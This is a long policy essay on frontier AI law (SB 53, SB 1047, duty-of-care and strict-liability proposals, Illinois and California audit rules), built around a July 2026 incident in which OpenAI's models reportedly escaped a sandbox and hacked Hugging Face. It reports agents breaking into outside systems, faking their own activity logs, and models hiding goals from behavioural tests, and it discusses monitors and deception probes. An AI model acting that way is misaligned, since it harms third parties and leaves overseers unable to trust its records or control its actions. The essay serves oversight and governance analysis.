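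Nobody is known to have died in the July hack, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, so the more likely grounds are harm to property and to fundamental rights. Property harm can count as serious at far less than $1 billion. The fundamental rights ground could apply if the attack exposed personal data, though KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the models had taken any customer data.

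According to the same analysis, future incidents may not be reportable. One possible gap is unreleased models, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that put a model on the European market. The July attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable model that it had not. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office. The RubyGems incident in May, which OpenAI did not report, may be an early example of such a gap.

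### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the hack. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the reporting provisions of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) mostly support him. Its 72-hour reporting rule covered a model acting on its own and a critical failure of the controls on a model, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Both kinds of event happened in July. The bill didn't require that anyone be injured, and it made no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in at one company did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

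Some of the bill's strongest safety duties would not have applied to an ordinary internal test. The bill exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation" from both the duty to assess a model and install safeguards and the ban on using or releasing an unreasonably dangerous one. The Attorney General could have argued that it was unreasonable to test hacking in a flawed sandbox with the filters off. OpenAI could have replied that it had to turn the filters off to find out what the models could do.

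The duties that began before training, including the duties to have a shutdown capability and to take reasonable care, had no such exemption. A court could have found that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care if better isolation and monitoring were practical and the danger was severe enough.

It is much less clear that these duties would have prevented the attack. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which an auditor would probably have missed too. OpenAI might not have had its first audit by July, since the bill required annual audits starting in January 2026. The ability to shut a model down helps only if the company has noticed that something is wrong.

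Monitoring is the most plausible way that SB 1047 could have helped. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it acknowledged that it did not monitor internal use in real time. An auditor could have flagged that gap without knowing about the software flaw. If OpenAI had then fixed it, its staff might have stopped the attack within hours. Earlier incident reports might also have helped, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. But OpenAI would have had to recognize that activity as a safety incident, and the state alleges that it ignored or missed the warning signs.

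SB 1047 would have been more useful for punishing OpenAI afterwards. If a court found a violation that led to property damage or theft, the Attorney General could have sought damages as well as the bill's penalty, which rose with the cost of training the model. The prospect of paying might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, though nobody can know how much. (Strict liability would go further, making a developer pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been.)

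Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and require companies to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which was designed to change as threats evolved.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna blamed the hack on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and wants a federal institute to regulate it. His argument for federal rather than state regulation would be more persuasive if Congress had passed a comprehensive AI law in the two years since the veto. A better objection to Wiener's view is that OpenAI already knew its models could be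 dangerous, and a general duty of care would not have helped its engineers find the weakness in the sandbox.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In late August, OpenAI asked California to add two requirements to SB 53, in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

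Both requirements would be prescriptive mandates, because developers would have to meet them regardless of what they had committed to in their own frameworks. They address the causes of the July hack more directly than a wider reporting rule would. But a duty to monitor does not by itself require a company to report its findings to the state.

Reporters disagree about how much OpenAI's position had changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the company had opposed SB 53, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that it lobbied against the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls the shift a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international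 ones but did not mention SB 53. The change since 2024 is clearer, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that year mainly on the grounds that Congress should regulate frontier models, and it now presents state laws as a foundation for a national standard.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to ask. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI might be able to absorb costs that its competitors could not. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain from a law that made its rivals pay for similar ones. These motives don't make the proposal bad. If the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, they would affect large rivals but not startups.

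### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before state agencies recommended stricter laws. The caption of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet.

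A violation of SB 53 could still support the suit without appearing in the caption, because the state can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The alleged facts would suit such a claim. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards, and SB 53 forbids large developers from breaking their published frameworks or misleading people about catastrophic risk. However, NPR's and the Associated Press's accounts of the suit and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* do not mention a claim under SB 53.

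Bonta had practical reasons to rely on older laws. He wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI had asked the legislature to impose similar duties on the whole industry. SB 53's penalty section does not mention court orders of this kind. The civil penalties he is seeking are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation rather than up to $1 million, but he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so OpenAI cannot defeat the suit just by showing that SB 53 did not require a report.

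The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems also hacked into places they should not have. Those disclosures do not show that OpenAI took adequate precautions, though they may be a good argument for suing Anthropic and Meta too.

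The independent report cannot settle that question either, because the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

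### A narrow definition or a weak kind of law?

The legislature could have avoided the missing report without giving up on transparency. Removing the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category would make SB 53 cover the July hack and probably many of the other incidents, and companies would still write their own safety standards. The state would then need to separate serious escapes from trivial ones. Scott Singer and his co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, list how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law. Still, 80 reports from one company seems manageable.

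A wider definition would have added little to what people learned about the Hugging Face attack, because the victim announced it within days. It would matter more for incidents that no victim notices or reveals. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which Reuters first reported in September. If OpenAI knew about that incident or the RubyGems one at the time, a wider definition could have led it to warn the state before July.

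Other problems would affect any law that relied on companies to report their own failures. OpenAI could not report an attack it had not noticed, and SB 53's 15-day deadline allows a report to arrive long after the damage. The state also has little way of knowing what a company has left out. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

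SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks is more relevant to prevention than its reporting rule, because a framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI committed in its framework to better monitoring or isolation than the July test had, Bonta could seek penalties under SB 53 for the violation. Changing the law's definition of an incident would not fix a framework with weak commitments.

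## A legal duty of care for AI developers

A duty of care would make a weak safety framework risky for the company that wrote it, because a court could decide that following the framework was not enough. The duty is to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and in American law almost everyone already owes it to the people they might injure. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) notes that it covers companies designing products and services, and that several parents are already suing chatbot developers for negligence. A statute on frontier models would therefore mostly change who can enforce the existing duty and when.

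### What a victim must prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

A court judges reasonable care by what a sensible developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time. Competitors' practices are evidence of reasonable care but don't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios then.

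Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a developer skips a test for biological risks, and a terrorist later makes a weapon with the model's help. The victims would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped the attack. The developer could reply that the terrorist would have got the same help from another model. It could also blame the terrorist's deliberate crime, though courts sometimes hold a company liable for failing to guard against a crime it should have foreseen.

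Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies these rules to the July 2026 attack in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* He writes that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. But AI models are neither employees nor legal persons, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff were careless. Its best argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the models' safeguards. Weil isn't sure that relaxing them was unreasonable, given what the company knew and the value of testing a less restricted model.

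### When a precaution is worth its cost

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand, who had written the tugboat opinion, gave courts a simple way to assess carelessness. Under the Hand formula, a person must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could fix a weakness in its model by delaying release at a cost of $50 million, and that the weakness might otherwise lead to a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so the duty of care requires the delay. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer may release the model without the fix. The expected loss equals the cost of the delay when the chance is 1 in 2,000.

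This assumes that the delay would remove the whole risk. If the delay removed only a quarter of a 1-in-1,000 risk, it would be worth $25 million, and the developer would have no duty to delay.

Nobody can tell a court which probability is right for a particular model, because no AI disaster on this scale has happened and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. The best-known estimates are about the whole technology, so they don't help a court decide what delaying one model would achieve. Dario Amodei, for example, said last year that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about technology, also questions the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" figures for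 catastrophic risk.

Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government should price the most severe AI risks, as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would probably help more in estimating the size of a loss than its probability, since one can estimate what an attack would destroy without knowing how likely it is.

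The uncertainty matters much less for cheap precautions. Better monitoring that cost $1 million would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of the same disaster by at least 1 in 100,000. So a duty of care could be fairly clear about basic monitoring but unclear about an expensive delay. In practice, courts rarely do this calculation and are more likely to consider whether the company tested its model, what the tests found and whether anyone acted on the warnings.

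### Acting before anyone is hurt

A statute can let the state enforce the duty of care before anyone is harmed. SB 1047's reasonable-care clause would have allowed this to some extent, through court orders. The table compares this approach with ordinary negligence.

| | Ordinary negligence | Statutory duty enforceable before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The victim | A public official, such as an attorney general |
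| When | After the harm | As soon as the developer fails to take reasonable care |
| Proof that carelessness caused harm | Required | Not required |
| Usual result | Compensation | A court order or a penalty |
| Access to evidence | The victim must get it from the developer during the lawsuit | The statute can let officials demand it in advance |

Acting before harm occurs makes most sense when the harm would be catastrophic, because compensation cannot help the dead and the company may be unable to pay the survivors. Nonnecke, writing about children and chatbots, argues that courts are "fundamentally reactive" and that Congress has already imposed safety duties in advance through its laws on motor vehicles and consumer products. But those laws rely heavily on specific government standards and recalls, so they are better precedents for technical standards than for a general duty of care.

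Early enforcement also makes a case harder to prove. A victim can point to an actual disaster, but an official who acts beforehand has to convince a judge that the risk is too high, and the judge may have little more than competing guesses about how likely a disaster is.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature passed a strong version of this duty in June 2025. Its RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant, roughly, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers did not need official permission to release a model, but a release could have broken the law even if the developer had fully followed its own safety plan. Because the ban applied to deployment, it probably would not have covered an internal test like the one that led to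 the Hugging Face attack.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendments that aligned the act with SB 53 also removed the ban. The New York and California legislatures have each approved an outside standard of care for frontier models, but neither state's frontier AI law now contains one.

### The Senate proposal

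The idea returned in Congress in September 2026. Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text, so most of the details come from Senate aides and lobbyists.

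A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the duty differently. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. This could be a significant change from ordinary negligence, where a victim has to get the evidence from the developer, because the developer would have to produce it when the secretary asked.

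The two descriptions could lead to different laws. A company might satisfy a duty to design products "with the goal of" preventing catastrophe by showing that it meant well, whereas a duty to take reasonable steps would depend on what it did. A duty about product design might also fail to cover how a company runs its own tests. Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out most cyberattacks. Klobuchar put more weight on making developers work with government experts to test their models.

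On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement. In November he told reporters that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

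Democrats will control that Congress, but President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules because he considers existing law adequate. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 to 44, so overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican votes there even if every Democrat agreed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee, has her own plan, which MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes as based on federal safety standards and independent audits. This suggests a general duty of care may not be the Democrats' main approach.

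### Strict liability

Weil argues that frontier AI developers should face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm their models cause no matter how careful they were. The law already applies strict liability to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks the July hack shows that frontier AI belongs in the same category. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid this kind of conduct and isolated the test from the internet. Those precautions failed, although Weil doesn't think they were obviously careless.

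Strict liability partly avoids the problem of the unknown probability. A court would not have to decide whether a $50 million delay was worthwhile, because the developer would pay for the disaster either way. The developer would have to make that judgment beforehand. It doesn't know the probability either, but it is better placed than a court to estimate it.

But bankruptcy caps a company's losses at what the company is worth. If the developer in the earlier example is worth $20 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster costs society $100 million on average but costs the company only $20 million. The company would save money by skipping the $50 million delay.

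To address this, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, starting when they use a model internally and perhaps earlier. Because some risks are too large to insure, he would also have courts consider punitive damages after smaller accidents, scaled to the uninsurable risk the developer had imposed. For example, if a model escaped and did minor damage, the developer would pay extra for the catastrophe the model might have caused.

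The second remedy seems much weaker, because the court would again have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, so a developer that caused $5 million in damage would probably owe less than $50 million in punitive damages, however close it came to causing a catastrophe.

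Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills along these lines. As Weil summarizes their principle, the developer pays if an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong for a human, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was careless. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that two bills in Congress would let people sue AI agents' developers and operators over hacking: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act.

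### Vagueness and hindsight

Critics of a duty of care say companies can't know in advance what it requires. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable" under the Senate proposal. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) supports regulation, proposing federal hazard levels modeled on those for nuclear sites and pathogens, but it also warns that without agreed standards courts "face greater uncertainty in determining liability".

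The standard of care for doctors and engineers is also vague, but courts have had many cases in which to work out what it requires. Frontier AI has very few such cases, and no one wants to wait for a series of catastrophes to provide more. The government could fill the gap by issuing standards that specify which precautions are normally enough. The law would then rely less on judges and more on officials, and, like prescriptive mandates, it would risk locking in bad practice.

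Hindsight can also distort a court's judgment, because a 1 in 10,000 risk tends to look obvious after a disaster. Reactions to the Hugging Face attack already differ widely on whether OpenAI was at fault. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it "a foreseeable governance failure" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). Weil, looking at much the same facts, was unsure that OpenAI had been careless. Dated test results and risk assessments would help a court judge what the company knew at the time. Enforcement before harm occurs avoids most of this problem, because there is no disaster yet to influence anyone's judgment.

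### Open models and published frameworks

A duty of care could discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, as critics feared SB 1047 would. The newsletter AI Central argues that federal duties would fall hardest on open developers, who often lack the legal and compliance staff of the largest labs. That argument is less persuasive for a company the size of Meta, and the Senate duty would cover only the most advanced models.

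Open developers still have a more serious worry. A company that gives its model away cannot watch for misuse, add safeguards later or raise prices to cover its legal costs, as a company that sells access can, so it would have to take nearly all its precautions before release. When a court considers whether a developer should have withheld a model, it should count the benefits of openness that would have been lost, but those benefits are spread across thousands of users and are hard to quantify.

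Published frameworks could also be used in court against the companies that wrote them. Courts often accept a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though usually not as proof. A broken commitment would help a plaintiff most if it was specific, so a duty of care could add to the reasons SB 53 already gives companies to keep their frameworks vague.

If every framework is weak, each developer can also cite the others as evidence that its own precautions were normal. The tugboat case limits this defense, but a judge who knows little about AI may hesitate to find that the few companies with the most expertise were careless.

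### What a statute would add to negligence law

Supporters of a statutory duty often answer these objections by pointing out that negligence law already applies to developers. They already face a vague standard, judged in hindsight, and their published promises can be used in court. Senator Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 partly on this basis. This is a good reply to the claim that a duty of care would create a wholly new kind of liability.

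It also means a statute that only repeated the existing duty would achieve very little. The useful additions are the powers to act before harm occurs and to demand evidence. A public enforcer would help too, because victims don't always sue. Weil noted in July that Hugging Face did not appear inclined to sue, even though OpenAI had identified itself, had described how it weakened the safeguards, and could afford to pay. California did sue OpenAI in November, but under older laws.

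A federal duty of care could leave victims worse off. The Senate proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, and most negligence law is state law. Unless the bill clearly preserved private lawsuits, a developer could argue that Congress had replaced them with a duty that only the federal government can enforce.

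## Mandatory independent audits

An outside auditor can discover that a developer has broken its safety framework without waiting for a victim to sue or an employee to speak up. But people use the word "audit" for three quite different checks:

1. Compliance: did the developer do what its framework commits it to do?
2. Adequacy: would the framework, if followed, keep catastrophic risk acceptably low?
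3. Safety: is this particular model safe enough to use or release?

Suppose a framework commits a developer to asking each new model 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens, and to releasing it only if it gets fewer than 40 right. The latest model gets 31 right, and the developer releases it. A compliance auditor reads the logs, confirms that the developer asked the questions and counted the score correctly, and reports no violations. An adequacy auditor would object that a short quiz reveals little about whether the model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. A safety auditor would have biologists try to get that guidance out of the model, and they might succeed. If they did, the developer would have released a dangerous model even though the compliance auditor had made no mistakes.

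An audit of compliance is the easiest kind to write into law because the developer has already supplied the standard. To judge whether that standard is adequate, an auditor needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and if the legislature doesn't decide that, a private auditing firm will. A safety audit, such as the external evaluation of models under the EU's Code of Practice, also needs tests that work.

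### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois chose to require compliance audits. SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of the same large developers that SB 53 covers. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

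The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section also contains the Illinois versions of SB 53's requirements for transparency reports and internal-risk summaries, and of its ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so the audit doesn't directly cover it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

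The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explaining any material deviations and recommending improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. This assessment of controls is the closest the Illinois audit comes to judging adequacy, but it covers whether the company is organized to carry out its framework, not whether the framework itself is adequate.

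Only the auditor and the developer are sure to see the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Under the act, even officials who ask for access get a redacted version, although National Law Review describes the full reports as going to the state. The developer makes those redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security. Legislators exempted any unredacted copies held by officials from the public records law, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain a full report sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

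A developer that skips the audit can owe up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Breaking the framework is also a violation, so the Attorney General could use an unfavorable report to start a case, though the report is not itself a violation. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### How California lost its audit clause

California nearly adopted a similar duty. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether large developers were following their own safety protocols. The results would have gone to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill's final passage that September.

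SB 53 is one of several AI bills that lost an audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care whose earlier versions also required audits. The committee doesn't identify who had the SB 53 clause removed, but it finds a possible explanation for the pattern in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups complained that there were no comprehensive standards for audits or robust rules for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit AI and how.

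The two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 begin to build that system. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, as Mondaq explains, only auditors registered with the state may check the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. They must report the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The state can cancel the registration of auditors who break the rules.

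SB 813 adds a voluntary credential. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing the risks of AI models can apply to become an independent verification organization. The state had until 2028 to publish the criteria, but Newsom's executive order of 18 September moved the deadline to 1 May 2027.

Neither law makes a developer hire anyone. A headline from CBS News described them as "requiring independent audits", but the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly provides that developers need not undergo an audit to operate in California. An earlier draft of SB 813 was more ambitious about standards, though its audits were voluntary too. It would have set up a commission to write "advanced safety standards", including criteria for whether a model's risk was appropriate to its purpose. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the necessary expertise. The final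 act has no commission, and applicants for the credential propose their own methods. (Newsom's expert panel has since recommended making independent testing compulsory.)

A voluntary audit gives a developer some help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer accused of negligence could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care. The victims could reply that the auditor had only checked whether the company followed a weak framework. Mondaq describes the clause as unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

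The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, not to what it found, so victims could presumably also use a report whose warnings the company ignored. A company has a reason to buy an audit if it expects a good report, but it may not want a written record of safeguards it suspects are poor. A voluntary system will therefore probably miss the developers that most need auditing.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

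President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A board committee receives the findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

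On paper, this is a more useful check than the one in Illinois. If a framework promises only that the company will monitor its models, a monitoring system that catches nothing could pass a compliance audit, but it should fail an audit of whether the system works. But the accord provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and it isn't a law, so no one can fine a company for ignoring it. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

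Two weeks earlier, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei had made a different promise, that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators can watch events as they happen, while annual auditors mostly read about them afterwards. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, too quickly for an annual auditor to stop it. An embedded evaluator might have stopped it, but only with access to the right monitoring data and someone senior willing to listen. The promise is also voluntary, as was Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company had already dropped.

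Anthropic had already proposed in June that the law require independent evaluators. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether they disagreed with its risk assessment. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the developer had treated them. Under a federal draft from the same month, licensed auditors would have checked twice a year whether developers complied and whether their frameworks were adequate.

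| Measure | Compulsory? | What the outsider checks | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, from 2026 | Compliance, including with the duty of reasonable care | The public, with redactions |
| California SB 53 (2025 draft) | Yes, from 2030 | Compliance | The Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | The public and state officials, with redactions |
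| Federal draft (June 2026) | Yes, twice a year | Compliance and adequacy | A federal center, which would publish aggregate findings |
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Yes | The developer's own assessment of risk | The public |
| White House accord | No | Whether controls and monitoring work | The company's board |

### Too few auditors

The complaint that AI auditors barely exist is a stronger argument against safety audits than against compliance audits. To check compliance, an auditor mostly compares the developer's promises with dates, test logs and signatures, which auditors in other industries do all the time. Illinois requires the audit firm to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, but not every team member has to be an expert. The state also needs few audits, since Brookings named only five companies that meet SB 53's thresholds,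 which are the same as Illinois's.

Few people outside the developers can judge whether a frontier model is safe, so qualified auditors are scarce. Delaying a mandate might not fix this, because firms have little reason to train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. Illinois created demand by requiring audits and gave the market about 18 months to respond. The risk is that companies will buy cheap certificates from whoever is available. California is registering auditors first, which reduces that risk but leaves the auditors without guaranteed customers. Anthropic's proposal would have the government fund new evaluators directly.

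### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Rif Saurous, who works at the testing group METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. His testimony is persuasive because it goes against METR's interest.

Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on fees. These rules stop the most obvious forms of corruption, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

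Soft pressure probably matters most when the framework is ambiguous. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor hoping for another contract would have had a good reason to accept OpenAI's reading of its own framework. An embedded evaluator could face even more pressure, because they would need the staff's cooperation every day.

Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that California license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who are not independent or competent enough. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Anthropic has proposed pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer's money. Assignment seems to protect independence better, because an auditor paid from a common pool would still want to please a developer that could choose someone else. But audit quality would then depend on officials who may not know which firms are competent.

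### What auditors can see

The Illinois act entitles auditors to "materials" but doesn't expressly let them question employees or run their own tests on a model. Materials may often be enough for a compliance audit, but records can be wrong even when the company is honest. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

Developers reasonably worry that a leaked document could help a competitor or someone planning an attack. Having auditors read documents on site removes much of this risk, although a ban on taking notes makes it hard to check a long technical record carefully. The federal draft would have given auditors access to personnel and unredacted records, and Anthropic's proposal adds access to the models.

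### What tests cannot prove

Full access to a model would not settle whether it is safe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testers who only observe what a model does cannot establish that it lacks hidden goals. A model that hides its goals during a test produces the same record as a model with no hidden goals. Behavioral tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because the testers see it use the ability, but they are much weaker evidence that an ability or a goal is absent.

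Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what rules presume and what outsiders can verify. Of the seven policies they examine most closely, only SB 53 gets their worst rating. That seems a little unfair, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Their argument also does little to weaken the case for compliance audits, since an auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised even if the tests prove little. But it is a serious objection to any law that treats a passed test as proof of safety, and to the public reading a clean compliance report that way.

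One remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment that did this with simple classifiers called linear probes. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with the lower detection rate would catch 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. Probes would be more useful in tests designed to elicit deception, where it should be more common.

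Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internals are too immature to close the gap alone. They want legal texts to limit how much weight behavioral tests can carry, and they want developers to let outside testers use probes and compare models before and after training. For now, they would add this access to existing voluntary testing arrangements instead of making it a legal duty. This is a cautious way to try immature methods, but testers would have to ask for more intrusive access from companies whose goodwill they need.

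## Requiring the ability to shut a model down

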